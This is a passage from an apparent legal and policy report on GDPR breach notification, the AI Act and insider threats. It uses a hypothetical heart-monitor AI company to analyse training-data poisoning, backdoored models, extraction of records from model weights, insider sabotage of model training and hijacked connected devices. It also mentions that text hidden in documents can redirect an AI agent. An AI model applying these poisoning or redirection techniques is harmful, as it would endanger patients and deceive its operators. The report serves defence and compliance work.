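The EDPB's Guidelines 9/2022 on breach notification, revised in March 2023, cover breaches of security with internal causes as well as outside attacks, so an engineer who accidentally overwrites patients' notes causes a breach just as an intruder would. A breach can also occur when the company's security was adequate, because an attacker can still defeat it. But security must have failed somehow. If the heart-monitor model misreads a clear trace only because it is inaccurate, the company has no breach to report.

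The failure must then have one of the effects listed in the definition. The definition lists alteration separately from disclosure, and the EDPB's guidelines classify unauthorised or accidental alteration as an "integrity breach". The other categories are confidentiality breaches (disclosure or access) and availability breaches (loss of access or destruction). An intruder who replaces a four-second pause in a patient's trace with normal beats causes a personal data breach without copying anything. It is still a breach if the company restores the trace from a backup the next morning, although the risk to the patient may then be small.

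An intruder who can change a record can usually read it too, which is unauthorised access. A company unsure whether an attack "altered" anything should therefore check what the attacker could see, because that access may be enough to show a personal data breach.

The data must also be personal. This requirement is the hardest to apply to AI attacks, because an attacker can tamper with a model or made-up records and affect a real person only later.

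### Seven cases from the heart-monitor company

| What happens | Is it a personal data breach? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits a real patient's note or trace | Yes | This is unauthorised alteration of personal data |
| An intruder adds 500 invented patients to the training set | **Doubtful**, probably not | Security failed, but the new records relate to nobody. The answer becomes yes if the intruder could also read or change real records |
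| Someone posts false medical text on public websites, and a model's developer collects it | Usually not; **doubtful** if the text is about real people | The poster did not break into the developer's systems, and the developer holds the text as it found it |
| An intruder plants a backdoor in the company's fine-tuned model, but nobody triggers it | **Doubtful** | Security failed, but the patients' records are unchanged. The answer depends on whether the weights contain personal data |
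| A corrupted model reveals a patient's record to an outsider | Yes | This is unauthorised disclosure |
| A poisoned model reads a true trace and reports it as normal | **Doubtful** | The trace is unchanged, and the false report is new data that was wrong from the start |
| A thief copies the fine-tuned weights but has not extracted any records | **Doubtful** | The answer depends on whether the weights contain personal data |

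The definition of a personal data breach is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. An attacker could teach the model to miss a dangerous rhythm by relabelling 400 real traces or by adding 500 traces from invented patients. Real patients would face much the same risk either way, but only the relabelling is clearly a breach.

When an attacker poisons public web text, a breach of security is hard to establish. Posting a comment on an open forum does not bypass anyone's security measures. It would stretch the word "breach" a long way to say that a developer had one because it failed to secure its pipeline with any filters. If the text makes false claims about a named cardiologist, the accuracy principle fits better. If the attacker hacked a clinic's website to change its page about the cardiologist, the clinic itself may have had a breach.

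The hardest case is when the model generates a false report from an accurate trace. One can argue that this is not a breach, because "alteration" means changing data that already exists and the model created something new. One can also argue that it is a breach, because the patient's file now contains a false assessment as a result of someone breaking the company's security. The second argument is stronger if the company saves the report in the file than if a nurse sees it once and it is not saved.

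The company will often not have to settle this question. If the model went wrong because an intruder relabelled real patients' traces, the relabelling was already a breach, and the false reports are among its consequences. The company still has to settle it if the attacker poisoned the training data with invented records, or if the model was already poisoned when the company downloaded it.

### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

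In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract training data about individuals from it or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the controller or someone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB also expects controllers to keep documents that support a claim of anonymity.

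Hamburg's data protection authority had taken nearly the opposite view of large language models in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that training breaks text into tokens, that the model stores only numbers describing how tokens relate to one another, and that these numbers alone contain no information about an individual. Storing such a model would therefore not count as processing personal data. The authority accepted that the prompts and outputs of a system built on the model can be personal data, and that the GDPR still applies to training. It did not consider successful extraction attacks proof that the weights contain personal data, partly because such attacks can take disproportionate effort.

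Hamburg's argument is weaker for corrupted models, although it is right that a model is not a database with one row per patient. Feng and Tramèr's "data traps", for example, store individual training examples in the weights. It would be odd to say that weights altered to store a patient's record do not contain it. The argument about tokens also concerns language models, so it may not apply to the part of the company's system that reads heart traces.

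Both sides can rely on the Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* (case C-413/23 P). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It replaced the names with codes, kept the key, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

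The Court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people it relates to. However, the SRB's duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected their comments, and the SRB could identify those people.

The ruling was not about AI models, but its reasoning helps distinguish the parties' positions. The heart-monitor company holds the original traces and knows whose they are. If someone can extract a trace from the weights, the company can identify the patient, so it would struggle to argue that the weights are anonymous in its own hands. A hospital that buys the model and cannot realistically extract traces or identify anyone has a better argument that the weights are anonymous in its hands. If a thief cannot identify anyone, the risk to patients is lower, but this does not affect whether the company lost personal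 data.

Two answers in the table change with the outcome of this dispute:

- **The unused backdoor.** If the weights contain personal data, the intruder had unauthorised access to it, so there was a breach. Whether the intruder also "altered" it is less certain, because a memorised trace may survive the change intact. On Hamburg's view there was a security incident but no personal data breach.
- **The stolen weights.** On the EDPB's view, the theft is a breach unless the chance of extraction is insignificant. On Hamburg's view, a breach could occur only when the thief gets a record out.

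The second result is a practical reason to prefer the EDPB's approach. A thief can run stolen weights on a private computer, so the company would probably never learn that extraction had succeeded. The company should treat its weights as personal data unless its own extraction tests give good grounds not to, and it should keep the results of those tests.

The other answers stay the same. A leaked record is personal data on either view once the model has produced it. One could say that training on the invented patients altered the personal data in the weights, but every ordinary training run changes the weights too.

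In November 2025, the European Commission proposed legislation to settle part of this question. Each organisation would have to assess from its own position whether people are identifiable, as William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, wants a broader test that covers inference and the linking of datasets. In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it departed from the Court's rulings and would greatly narrow the definition of personal data.

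The member states declined to change the definition. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note from June, warned that changing it would make the law apply differently depending on each organisation's capabilities, which would make supervision much more complex. The Council instead wants a separate article on pseudonymisation. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), coded data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it, but processors would always remain under the GDPR. The heart-monitor company's cloud host therefore could not escape its duties by saying it cannot tell whose traces it stores.

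Another part of the Council's work fits poorly with Hamburg's view. A May 2026 draft (Council of the EU, 2026) would require controllers to erase stray sensitive data they find in training datasets "or in the AI system or AI model", which implies that a model can contain personal data.

### The 72-hour clock and the risk thresholds

The GDPR sets a different threshold for each response to a breach:

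- The controller must document every breach internally, including its effects and what the controller did about it.
- It must notify the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms.
- It must tell the people affected if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. There are exceptions, for instance if strong encryption makes the stolen data unreadable.

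If a thief takes an encrypted backup but the key is safe and the company has another copy, the company will probably only need to document the theft. The company will almost certainly have to notify the authority and tell the patient if an intruder hides the patient's four-second pauses.

The controller must notify the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If it takes longer than 72 hours, it must explain the delay. It can report what it knows first and add details later, so an unfinished investigation does not justify waiting.

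Under the EDPB's guidelines, a controller is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly before the notification period starts, but it must begin the investigation promptly. If the labelling contractor discovers the breach, it must tell the company without undue delay, and the EDPB regards the company as aware once the contractor does so.

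### When the company finds the poison months later

Suppose that on 12 February somebody uses a reviewer's account to change 400 labels from "dangerous" to "normal". On 1 March the company fine-tunes its model on those labels. On 2 June a cardiologist reports a missed warning, and two days later engineers confirm that the model often misses that heart rhythm. At that point, the cause could still be bias, drift or honest error. At 10:00 on Tuesday 9 June, the version history shows that one account made all 400 changes in one night, and the reviewer denies making them.

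The company is now reasonably certain, so it has until 10:00 on Friday 12 June to notify the authority. It is not late merely because the attack happened in February. But a regulator might argue that the notification period started on 4 June, if a quick look at the version history that day would have shown the changes.

Without a version history, the company might never become reasonably certain that anyone had tampered with the labels, so the notification clock might never start. To keep the awareness test from rewarding bad record-keeping, the EDPB expects controllers to have measures for detecting breaches and to act on early signs. A company that cannot tell an attack from a run of mistakes may avoid missing the deadline but still be in breach of its security duty.

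The risk is also hard to assess in three days. By Friday the company knows which labels changed, but not how many warnings the model missed between March and June. To find out, it would have to run a clean earlier model on three months of stored traces and ask cardiologists to check the differences. It should notify the authority based on the plausible harm and send the figures later.

It is also unclear whom the company must tell. The 400 altered labels belong to at most 400 patients, or 1% of the 40,000, but the model may miss the dangerous rhythm in any patient who has it, including people who joined in May. The threshold for notifying the authority covers them, because it refers to "natural persons", as Article 32 does. The duty to tell people refers to "the data subject", which most naturally means someone whose data the breach affected. On that narrow reading, the GDPR would require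 the company to tell patients whose old traces had the wrong label, but not a new patient who never got a warning. The company should tell everyone who might have missed a warning, whichever reading is correct.

### The proposed change to 96 hours and high risk

The Commission's November 2025 proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would also reduce the number of breach reports. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* lists the main changes as a 96-hour deadline, a higher risk threshold, a common reporting template and a single EU entry point for reports under several laws.

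*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EU ambassadors agreed the Council's position on 21 October 2026. The Council accepts most of what the Commission wanted on breaches. According to Cornelißen, a controller would have to notify the authority only if a breach was likely to result in a high risk. It would have 96 hours to do so, through a national entry point that also takes reports under the EU's cybersecurity laws. The Council rejected the single EU entry point, although *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) mentions plans for an EU-level information point.

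The Council accepted the higher threshold before it accepted the longer deadline. The May draft kept the 72-hour deadline. The presidency explained in its note that if controllers had to report only high-risk breaches, there was a case for requiring those reports sooner, especially when the breaches involved highly sensitive data. It switched to 96 hours in June because several member states wanted more simplification.

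Under the May draft, controllers would still have to assess and document every breach. The EDPB would publish lists of circumstances that are likely and unlikely to result in a high risk, and review the lists at least every three years. Controllers would keep reporting directly to their data protection authority until the national entry points were ready.

None of this is law yet. Talks cannot start until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees produced a joint draft report in June (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026), and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. A company that adopted the proposed 96-hour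 deadline now could miss the current one.

### Whether fewer reports would be better

The best evidence for requiring fewer reports is that the regulators who receive them support the change. In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS backed both the higher threshold and the longer deadline. According to the EDPS (2026) press release, this would significantly reduce the administrative burden without affecting the protection of personal data. They strongly opposed other parts of the same proposal, so they were not simply going along with the Commission. Fewer reports about misdirected letters would also leave authorities more time for serious attacks.

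The financial case is less clear. The Commission expects savings of at least €5 billion by 2029, but Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) notes that this figure covers the wider package, not just the breach rules. Companies would still have to investigate and document every breach, so they would mostly save the work of filling in the form and answering the authority's questions. A common template could save some of that work even under the present threshold. The EDPB has drafted one, and its consultation closed in August 2026.

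For poisoning, an extra day makes little difference, because working out what a poisoned model did can take weeks. The higher reporting threshold matters more. Suppose an intruder at a labelling contractor changes 30 labels for each of five device makers, and all five companies catch the changes before training. No patient was in danger, so each company could reasonably decide that the risk was not high. Under the current rules, at least some of them would probably report it, and an authority that compared the reports could spot a campaign. Under the new rules, all five might only record the incident internally, leaving the authority with no reports to compare.

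The threshold could also discourage companies from reporting doubtful cases. At present, a company can notify the authority of a moderate risk without having to tell its patients. If the thresholds matched, notifying the authority would mean accepting that the risk was high, which is also the test for telling patients. A company that didn't want to write to 40,000 people would have a reason to judge the risk lower, at a point when nobody could easily prove it wrong.

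Supporters can answer that companies could still report voluntarily and that the authority may ask to see their internal records, though it is unlikely to ask about an attack it has never heard of. The higher threshold seems sensible for small leaks, whose consequences a company can usually judge quickly, but riskier for tampering with AI data. The EDPB could keep most of the benefit by using its planned lists to name unauthorised changes to health data that trains or feeds a medical AI system as likely to result in a high risk, unless the company caught them before use.

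### Serious-incident reports under the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. This duty depends on the harm the system causes, not on whether a personal data breach occurred. Serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

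| | GDPR today | Council's position on the GDPR | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Controller | Controller | Provider |
| What triggers a report to the authority | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | A personal data breach likely to result in a high risk | A serious incident linked to a high-risk AI system |
| Longest normal deadline after becoming aware | 72 hours | 96 hours | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

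The AI Act's reporting duty can cover the hardest case under the GDPR, in which a system produces a false output from accurate personal data. Suppose an attacker poisons a hiring system with invented applicants, and the system then rejects real women because of their sex. Every real applicant's file is correct, so it is doubtful whether there was a personal data breach. But the provider would have to report the unlawful discrimination under the AI Act once the rules for high-risk hiring systems apply.

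Article 73 of the AI Act would cover fewer of the heart-monitor company's incidents, because for AI in medical devices it covers only infringements of fundamental rights law. Harm to patients' health falls under the medical device rules, which have their own reporting requirements. If a corrupted model leaked patients' heart traces, the company might have to report under both the GDPR and the AI Act, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. This question will not arise in practice for the company until August 2028.

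Article 55 already requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. If the heart-monitor company's base model did not pose that risk, its publisher would have no such duty, and the company might learn of a backdoor only from the news.

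## Insiders: staff, contractors and others with legitimate access

When the heart-monitor company traces 400 altered labels to one reviewer's account, it still doesn't know who altered them or why. The reviewer may have done it out of spite or for money, he may have run a clean-up script on the wrong folder, or somebody may have stolen his password. The labels look the same in every case, but each would need a different fix.

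### Malicious, careless and compromised insiders

A malicious insider intends to do damage or steal something. An outsider who wants to poison the heart model has to guess which rhythms are rare, what the company tests for and when it will next fine-tune the model. An engineer at the company knows all of this and can poison it using the usual tools and a valid signing key. He may also attend the meetings where his colleagues investigate what went wrong.

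A careless insider has the same access as a malicious one. He can accidentally wipe a training set without getting past any defences, or copy test traces into the training data, which makes the model score better than it should. The attack on Capita began when an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Careless insiders have less reason than malicious ones to hide what they did, so a company that doesn't punish honest mistakes may hear about them sooner.

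A compromised insider is someone whose access an outsider controls through a stolen password or a bribe. A thief who logs in to a reviewer's account has the reviewer's permissions, but may do so at odd hours or open folders the reviewer never uses. A bribed reviewer may be harder to detect because he works from his usual desk at his usual time. Requiring a code from the reviewer's phone at login would help keep the thief out, but would not stop a reviewer who has taken a bribe. Dismissing the bribed reviewer may not end the problem, because whoever paid him can approach someone else.

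### ByteDance: sabotage of model training

In August 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern from its commercial technology team. It accused him of tampering with code to disrupt a research project's model training in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology, and said official projects were unaffected. ByteDance called rumours that the sabotage hit 8,000 processors and cost more than $10 million seriously exaggerated.

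The intern gave his own account on a podcast in October 2026. According to *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026), he admitted using a program written with GPT to stop or stall another intern's jobs about five times in ten days. He said the other intern had been stopping other people's jobs, and he rejected the word "poisoning".

Several former colleagues then published a very different account under their own names, alleging that the sabotage lasted about four months and affected two projects. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) reports that they accuse him of corrupting model weights as well as code. He had not answered these new allegations by mid-October, though on the podcast he denied touching anyone else's experiments.

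He says the jobs stopped, which would make the main harm a loss of availability. His colleagues say training continued but went wrong, which would make it a loss of integrity and harder to detect. They describe weeks of checking hardware, data and settings for faults that came and went.

凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), citing the colleagues' document, reports that the breakthrough came on 30 July 2024, when a team member happened to notice altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only the intern and the machine's owner had used it. The colleagues also say the intern had been joining the team's debugging meetings.

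A Beijing court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had sought, and rejected the company's other claims. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026. Neither side's account mentions personal data, so this was probably not a personal data breach, but the same access to a medical model could have endangered patients.

### Google: a year of copying

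Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied documents about the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes evidence that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. By then he had founded an AI company in China.

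In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge overturned the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions, and *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

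In closing arguments, Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". This should worry other companies, because if a disorganized thief could upload documents for most of a year at Google, a careful one could probably do the same at a maker of heart monitors.

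This was a loss of confidentiality, but it involved trade secrets, not personal data. If Ding had copied 40,000 patients' heart traces in the same way, the first upload would have been a personal data breach, even if he never opened the files.

### Ring: staff who could watch customers

The third case does involve personal data. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's home security camera company, had let any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos. One employee allegedly spent several months viewing thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, until a colleague found out. Ring later restricted access, but it could not tell how many other people had misused their access, because it had not monitored who watched which videos.

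Some of the viewing was part of an AI data pipeline, as Ring had people review customers' videos to help train its algorithms. Under its settlement with the FTC, Ring had to pay $5.8 million and delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, even though nobody had tampered with the models.

Ring (2023) denied breaking the law. It said that the FTC had mischaracterised its security practices and that the company had dealt with the problems before the investigation began. Because the case settled, no court tested the allegations.

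### A prison sentence in Beijing

In a 2026 case concerning availability, a court sentenced an algorithm engineer, identified only as Wang, to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes the case as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

A short summary from DoNews (2026), labelled as machine-generated, adds that in September 2024 Wang logged in to a disused server cluster without permission and mistakenly deleted 89 terabytes of another department's training data. If that is right, he was malicious or at least reckless in logging in but careless in deleting the data, and a company that classes each insider as either malicious or careless may misjudge people like him.

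### What the GDPR requires of the employer

Article 29 of the GDPR forbids anyone who works under a controller's or processor's authority from processing personal data except on the controller's instructions, unless the law requires it. Article 32(4) requires controllers and processors to "take steps to ensure" that people follow this rule. A written policy is one such step, but it does little to keep reviewers to their own labels if the company's system lets them edit everyone's.

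In *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), case C-741/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a company can blame an employee. A German lawyer who used juris's legal database told the company in November 2018 to stop using his data for marketing, but it sent him leaflets in January and May 2019. When he claimed compensation, juris argued that an employee had failed to follow its instructions.

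The Court held that a controller cannot avoid liability merely by pointing to an employee's failure. Employees act under the controller's authority, so the controller must make sure that they apply its instructions correctly. Letting controllers avoid liability this way would greatly weaken the right to compensation.

A controller still has a defence if it can prove that no failure in its own data protection duties, including security, caused the damage. Suppose a patient suffers harm because a reviewer took a bribe. If the company limited editing rights, compared new labels with the previous model's output and followed up the differences, it may be able to show that he succeeded despite good security. If nobody ever checked his work, the company has no realistic defence.

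A company would gain little by arguing that sabotage differs from the ordinary failure in the juris case because a saboteur has stopped acting under its authority. The EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors give this argument some support, since they treat an employee who takes data for his own purposes as a third party and, for that use, a controller in his own right. But the hackers in the Bulgarian tax case were plainly third parties, and the agency still had to prove that its security was appropriate.

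### Morrisons and the employee with a grudge

The UK Supreme Court considered a data leak by a malicious employee in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). An internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons resented a disciplinary warning. His job included passing payroll data to the company's outside auditors. He kept a copy and published the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online, and thousands of them sued the company.

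The claim that reached the Supreme Court relied on vicarious liability, the rule that an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer did nothing wrong. The Court ruled for Morrisons because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta, not his employer's business, so publishing the data was not closely enough connected with his job. The judges added that data protection law did not rule out vicarious liability in principle.

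The British and European rulings answer different questions, though they can look contradictory. In Morrisons, the trial judge had already rejected the claim that the company's own failings caused the leak, so the remaining question was whether it was liable for someone else's wrong. In juris, the company tried to excuse itself by blaming someone else's failure. A controller with poor security could lose under either approach. Morrisons mainly helps employers whose own security was good enough, and only in the UK, where courts may consider the juris ruling but need not follow it.

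Motive can therefore matter a great deal in a British court. A reviewer who mislabels traces to hurt his employer is in a similar position to the auditor at Morrisons. One who clicks "normal" on everything to meet a daily target is doing his job badly, so his employer is much more likely to be liable.

### Whether an employee is an "unauthorised third party"

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter them. The Act does not define "third party", so it is uncertain whether the term covers the provider's own staff.

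One argument against including insiders is that, in ordinary language, a company's employee is not a third party to the company. The GDPR's definition of "third party" supports this, since it excludes people authorised to process data under the controller's direct authority, and the Court in juris treated employees as part of the controller's organisation. Article 15(4) of the AI Act also deals separately with errors and faults that arise when a system interacts with people, and that provision seems to fit careless insiders better.

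The opposing argument relies on the word "unauthorised". The company authorised its reviewer to label traces honestly, not to falsify them. Once he falsifies them for his own purposes, he resembles the employee whom the EDPB treats as a third party. Article 15(5) also lists attacks that manipulate training data, and it does not limit who carries them out. It would be odd if the Act required defences against an outsider who changes 400 labels but not against the person best placed to change them.

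The second reading is better for deliberate attacks, though a court could easily disagree. The choice between readings will often not matter. A thief with a stolen password is a third party under any reading. In ordinary language, a clinic's employee or a contractor's reviewer is also a third party in relation to the company. For patients' data, Article 32(4) of the GDPR covers staff anyway. The choice matters most if one of the company's own engineers sabotages the factory test-bench data, which the GDPR does not protect.

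### What the controls would have changed

Four controls come up repeatedly in security guidance. Least privilege means giving people only the access their work requires. Two-person approval prevents anyone from changing a dataset or a model's weights alone. Access logs record who read or changed what. Departure procedures remove people's access when they leave. The table gives a judgement of how each control would have affected the four cases, assuming the published accounts and allegations are accurate.

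| Control | ByteDance | Google | Ring | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Could have kept the intern off a colleague's machine | Might have reduced what Ding could copy | Would have prevented most of the viewing | Could have kept Wang off the cluster |
| Two-person approval for changes | Useful only if machines refused to run unapproved code | No effect, as he changed nothing | No effect | Could have stopped the deletion |
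| Access logs | Pointed to the intern, but only once someone checked | An alert about the uploads could have stopped him early | Would have shown who else watched | Would have identified him but not restored the data |
| Departure procedures | No effect, as he still worked there | Too late, as the files were already in his own account | Little effect | Would have helped if his login was left over from earlier work |

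Least privilege is the most useful control across the four cases, and it can also limit poisoning. Suppose 20 reviewers share the heart-monitor company's 200,000 traces, and 1,000 of those show the rare, dangerous rhythm. If the software assigns traces at random and lets reviewers label only their own, each will see about 50 of the 1,000, so no single reviewer could mislabel 400. The software should also stop reviewers from choosing or swapping traces, or a dishonest reviewer could collect the ones that show the rhythm he wants.

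Two-person approval is most useful for changes to existing labels, since checking every new one would cost too much. The company might require approval whenever someone changes more than 20 labels in a day. But a patient attacker could change 20 a day and finish all 400 in 20 working days without needing approval. A limit on the monthly total would prevent this. The second person also needs to see how the labels changed. A manager who sees only "400 labels updated" will probably click "approve", but would probably ask why if the request showed that all 400 went from "dangerous" to "normal".

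The server should load model weights only if two people have signed them, so that the engineer who trained the model cannot release it alone. Neither signer should be able to give himself the other's signing rights. One person should be able to restore an earlier approved model, because if the current one is failing to detect dangerous heart rhythms overnight, a patient could die while staff wait for a second signature.

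Access logs should be append-only and record reading as well as editing, because someone who only copies data leaves no altered records. Ring had no such log and could not determine how many people had improperly accessed data. The people who administer the training servers should not review the logs, because they may be reviewing evidence of their own misconduct.

When someone resigns, the company should review what they copied over the previous months, since they may have copied files before resigning. It should also remove access when people change teams or their contracts end, and cancel any keys or passwords they shared with others.

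An AI agent with an employee's permissions needs the same limits. It can change thousands of labels in the time a reviewer takes to change one, and text hidden in a document may redirect it. It should have its own account, so that the logs separate its actions from those of the person who started it, and a person should approve any bulk change. Article 29 refers to a "person" acting under the controller's authority. Software is not a person, so the company would find it even harder to blame the agent than to blame an employee.

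### The privacy cost of watching staff

Most of what a malicious insider does looks like normal work, so software that searches for suspicious behaviour mostly flags innocent people. Suppose 200 people each work on the heart-monitor pipeline for 250 days a year, a total of 50,000 working days. One of them is malicious and acts on ten of those days. A tool that catches half of the bad days and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce five correct alerts and about 500 false ones, so a manager who confronted an employee over every alert would be wrong about 99% of the time.

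Records of what employees do are personal data too, so the GDPR protects them. Consent is a poor legal basis for monitoring because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, so the company generally needs another basis. It also has to tell staff what it records and be able to show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. The logs themselves need protecting, because a manager could use a record of who was at their desk and when to bully staff.

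The four cases offer little support for the most intrusive methods, such as recording keystrokes or capturing screens. Login records identified the intern. A log of who opened which video would have let Ring answer the question it could not, and an alert about large uploads to personal accounts might have stopped Ding. All of these track what happens to the data without keeping a general record of how somebody spends the day. The heart-monitor company could log every trace that a reviewer opens without monitoring his messages.

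It should keep those logs for longer than a few weeks. Ding's uploads went on for most of a year, and the company in the earlier example took from February to June to find its altered labels. A year would be reasonable for records of changes to labels and weights, with a shorter period for details that are more about the employee than the data.

Patients may also want to see the logs. In *Pankki S* (2023), a man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank asked which colleagues had looked at his records. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know when and why they had looked, but not usually who they were, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights. This protects staff who were following instructions, but a reviewer who looked up his ex-wife's heart traces would have a much weaker claim to anonymity.

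## Connected devices as sources of data and points of entry

Each heart monitor has legitimate access to the company's systems, as an employee does, but it sits in a patient's bedroom, where the company cannot inspect it. The model is trained on the monitors' readings and analyses them, so an attacker who controls a monitor can feed the model false data. The monitor also links the patient's home network to the company's cloud service, and the attacker may be able to use it to break into either.

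### Common weaknesses

Some manufacturers ship every unit with the same password. An attacker can then buy one monitor, find its password and try it on the others. Different passwords are little better if they follow a pattern, such as "monitor00001" and "monitor00002". A secret key that the maker copies into every unit's software causes the same problem, and patients can't change it.

Missing updates are another weakness. The company might fix a flaw within a day, but some monitors could remain vulnerable months later because they are offline or because patients keep postponing the restart. If 95% of the monitors install the update, 2,000 remain open to attack. Attackers can also study the update to work out what it fixed.

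Monitors and phone apps communicate with the cloud through an interface. The server behind it must authenticate each request, by confirming which person or device sent it, and authorise it, by confirming that the sender may see the data requested. A server that only authenticates requests will give other people's data to any genuine customer who asks for it.

Connected devices can stay in use for a long time. Over ten years, researchers will probably find flaws in a monitor's software, and its maker may stop issuing updates or go out of business. Hospitals have enough inadequately supported devices that NHS England's *Guidance for procuring and deploying connected medical devices* covers them. It says they are sometimes called "legacy" devices.

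### One hijacked monitor

Suppose an attacker uses an unpatched flaw to take control of one monitor. The patient wearing it is in the most immediate danger, because the attacker can send normal heartbeats while the patient's heart is pausing. But if the false trace looks normal, the reviewer will label it normal, and the model will learn nothing harmful from training on it.

The attacker could do more damage to the model by faking an emergency. A healthy patient's monitor sends a rare, dangerous rhythm. A nurse phones, finds that the patient is fine, and correctly marks the warning as a false alarm. The company adds that mark to the next round of fine-tuning, which teaches the model to ignore a real danger sign. The cap of 20 traces per monitor would limit the damage only if the company also counts traces that come back through nurses' feedback.

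The attacker's other route is the cloud account. The monitor stores a credential, such as a secret token, and sends it to the server with each upload. An attacker who copies the token can use it from a laptop. If the server accepts the token only for uploading that patient's readings, the attacker gains little. If the server also accepts it for downloads, the attacker gets the patient's history. If the server fails to check which monitor the token belongs to, the attacker may get the readings of all 40,000 patients. That would be a personal data breach, and the company would almost certainly have to report it.

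An attacker can also combine the routes. Someone who can upload under any patient's name could add one false trace from each of 90 monitors and stay well below the cap.

The company should therefore assume that an attacker already controls some of its monitors. Every monitor needs its own key, preferably stored in a chip that makes the key hard to copy. Each should be allowed to upload readings for only one patient, and the company should be able to cancel one monitor's key without disconnecting the rest.

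### What checks across devices can detect

A second sensor on the same patient is the most direct check. If the heart monitor reports steady beats while a pulse sensor on the wrist detects nothing for four seconds, at least one of them is wrong. To avoid a mismatch, the attacker would have to control both devices and keep their false readings consistent. But a loose wrist strap would also cause a mismatch, so the system should alert a nurse rather than just discard the reading.

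Comparing data from different patients can reveal copies. No two hearts produce exactly the same electrical trace, so identical traces from two homes suggest that someone is replaying a recording. Comparing fingerprints of the traces will catch exact copies, but an attacker can defeat this check by adding a little noise.

Comparing groups of monitors can detect an attack that would not show up in any single trace. Suppose that 2% of monitors record a long pause on a typical night, and that 300 monitors still run an old version of the software. About six of them should record a pause. If pauses in different patients are independent, the chance that none of the 300 records one is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so a night with no pauses in that group would be a good reason to inspect the monitors. This check would not protect a single patient targeted by an attacker, because any one monitor normally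 records no pause on 98% of nights.

It would also produce false alarms, about one every nine nights if the company compared 50 such groups nightly. If an attacker corrupted all the monitors at once through a malicious update, the company would have no uncorrupted group to compare them with, although it could still compare their readings with last month's.

These checks, like the rules for combining updates in federated learning, can mistake data from patients with rare conditions for suspicious data, because it looks unusual too. The company should set suspicious traces aside for a cardiologist, because deleting them automatically may remove the patients the model most needs to learn from.

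### DJI: the cloud service failed

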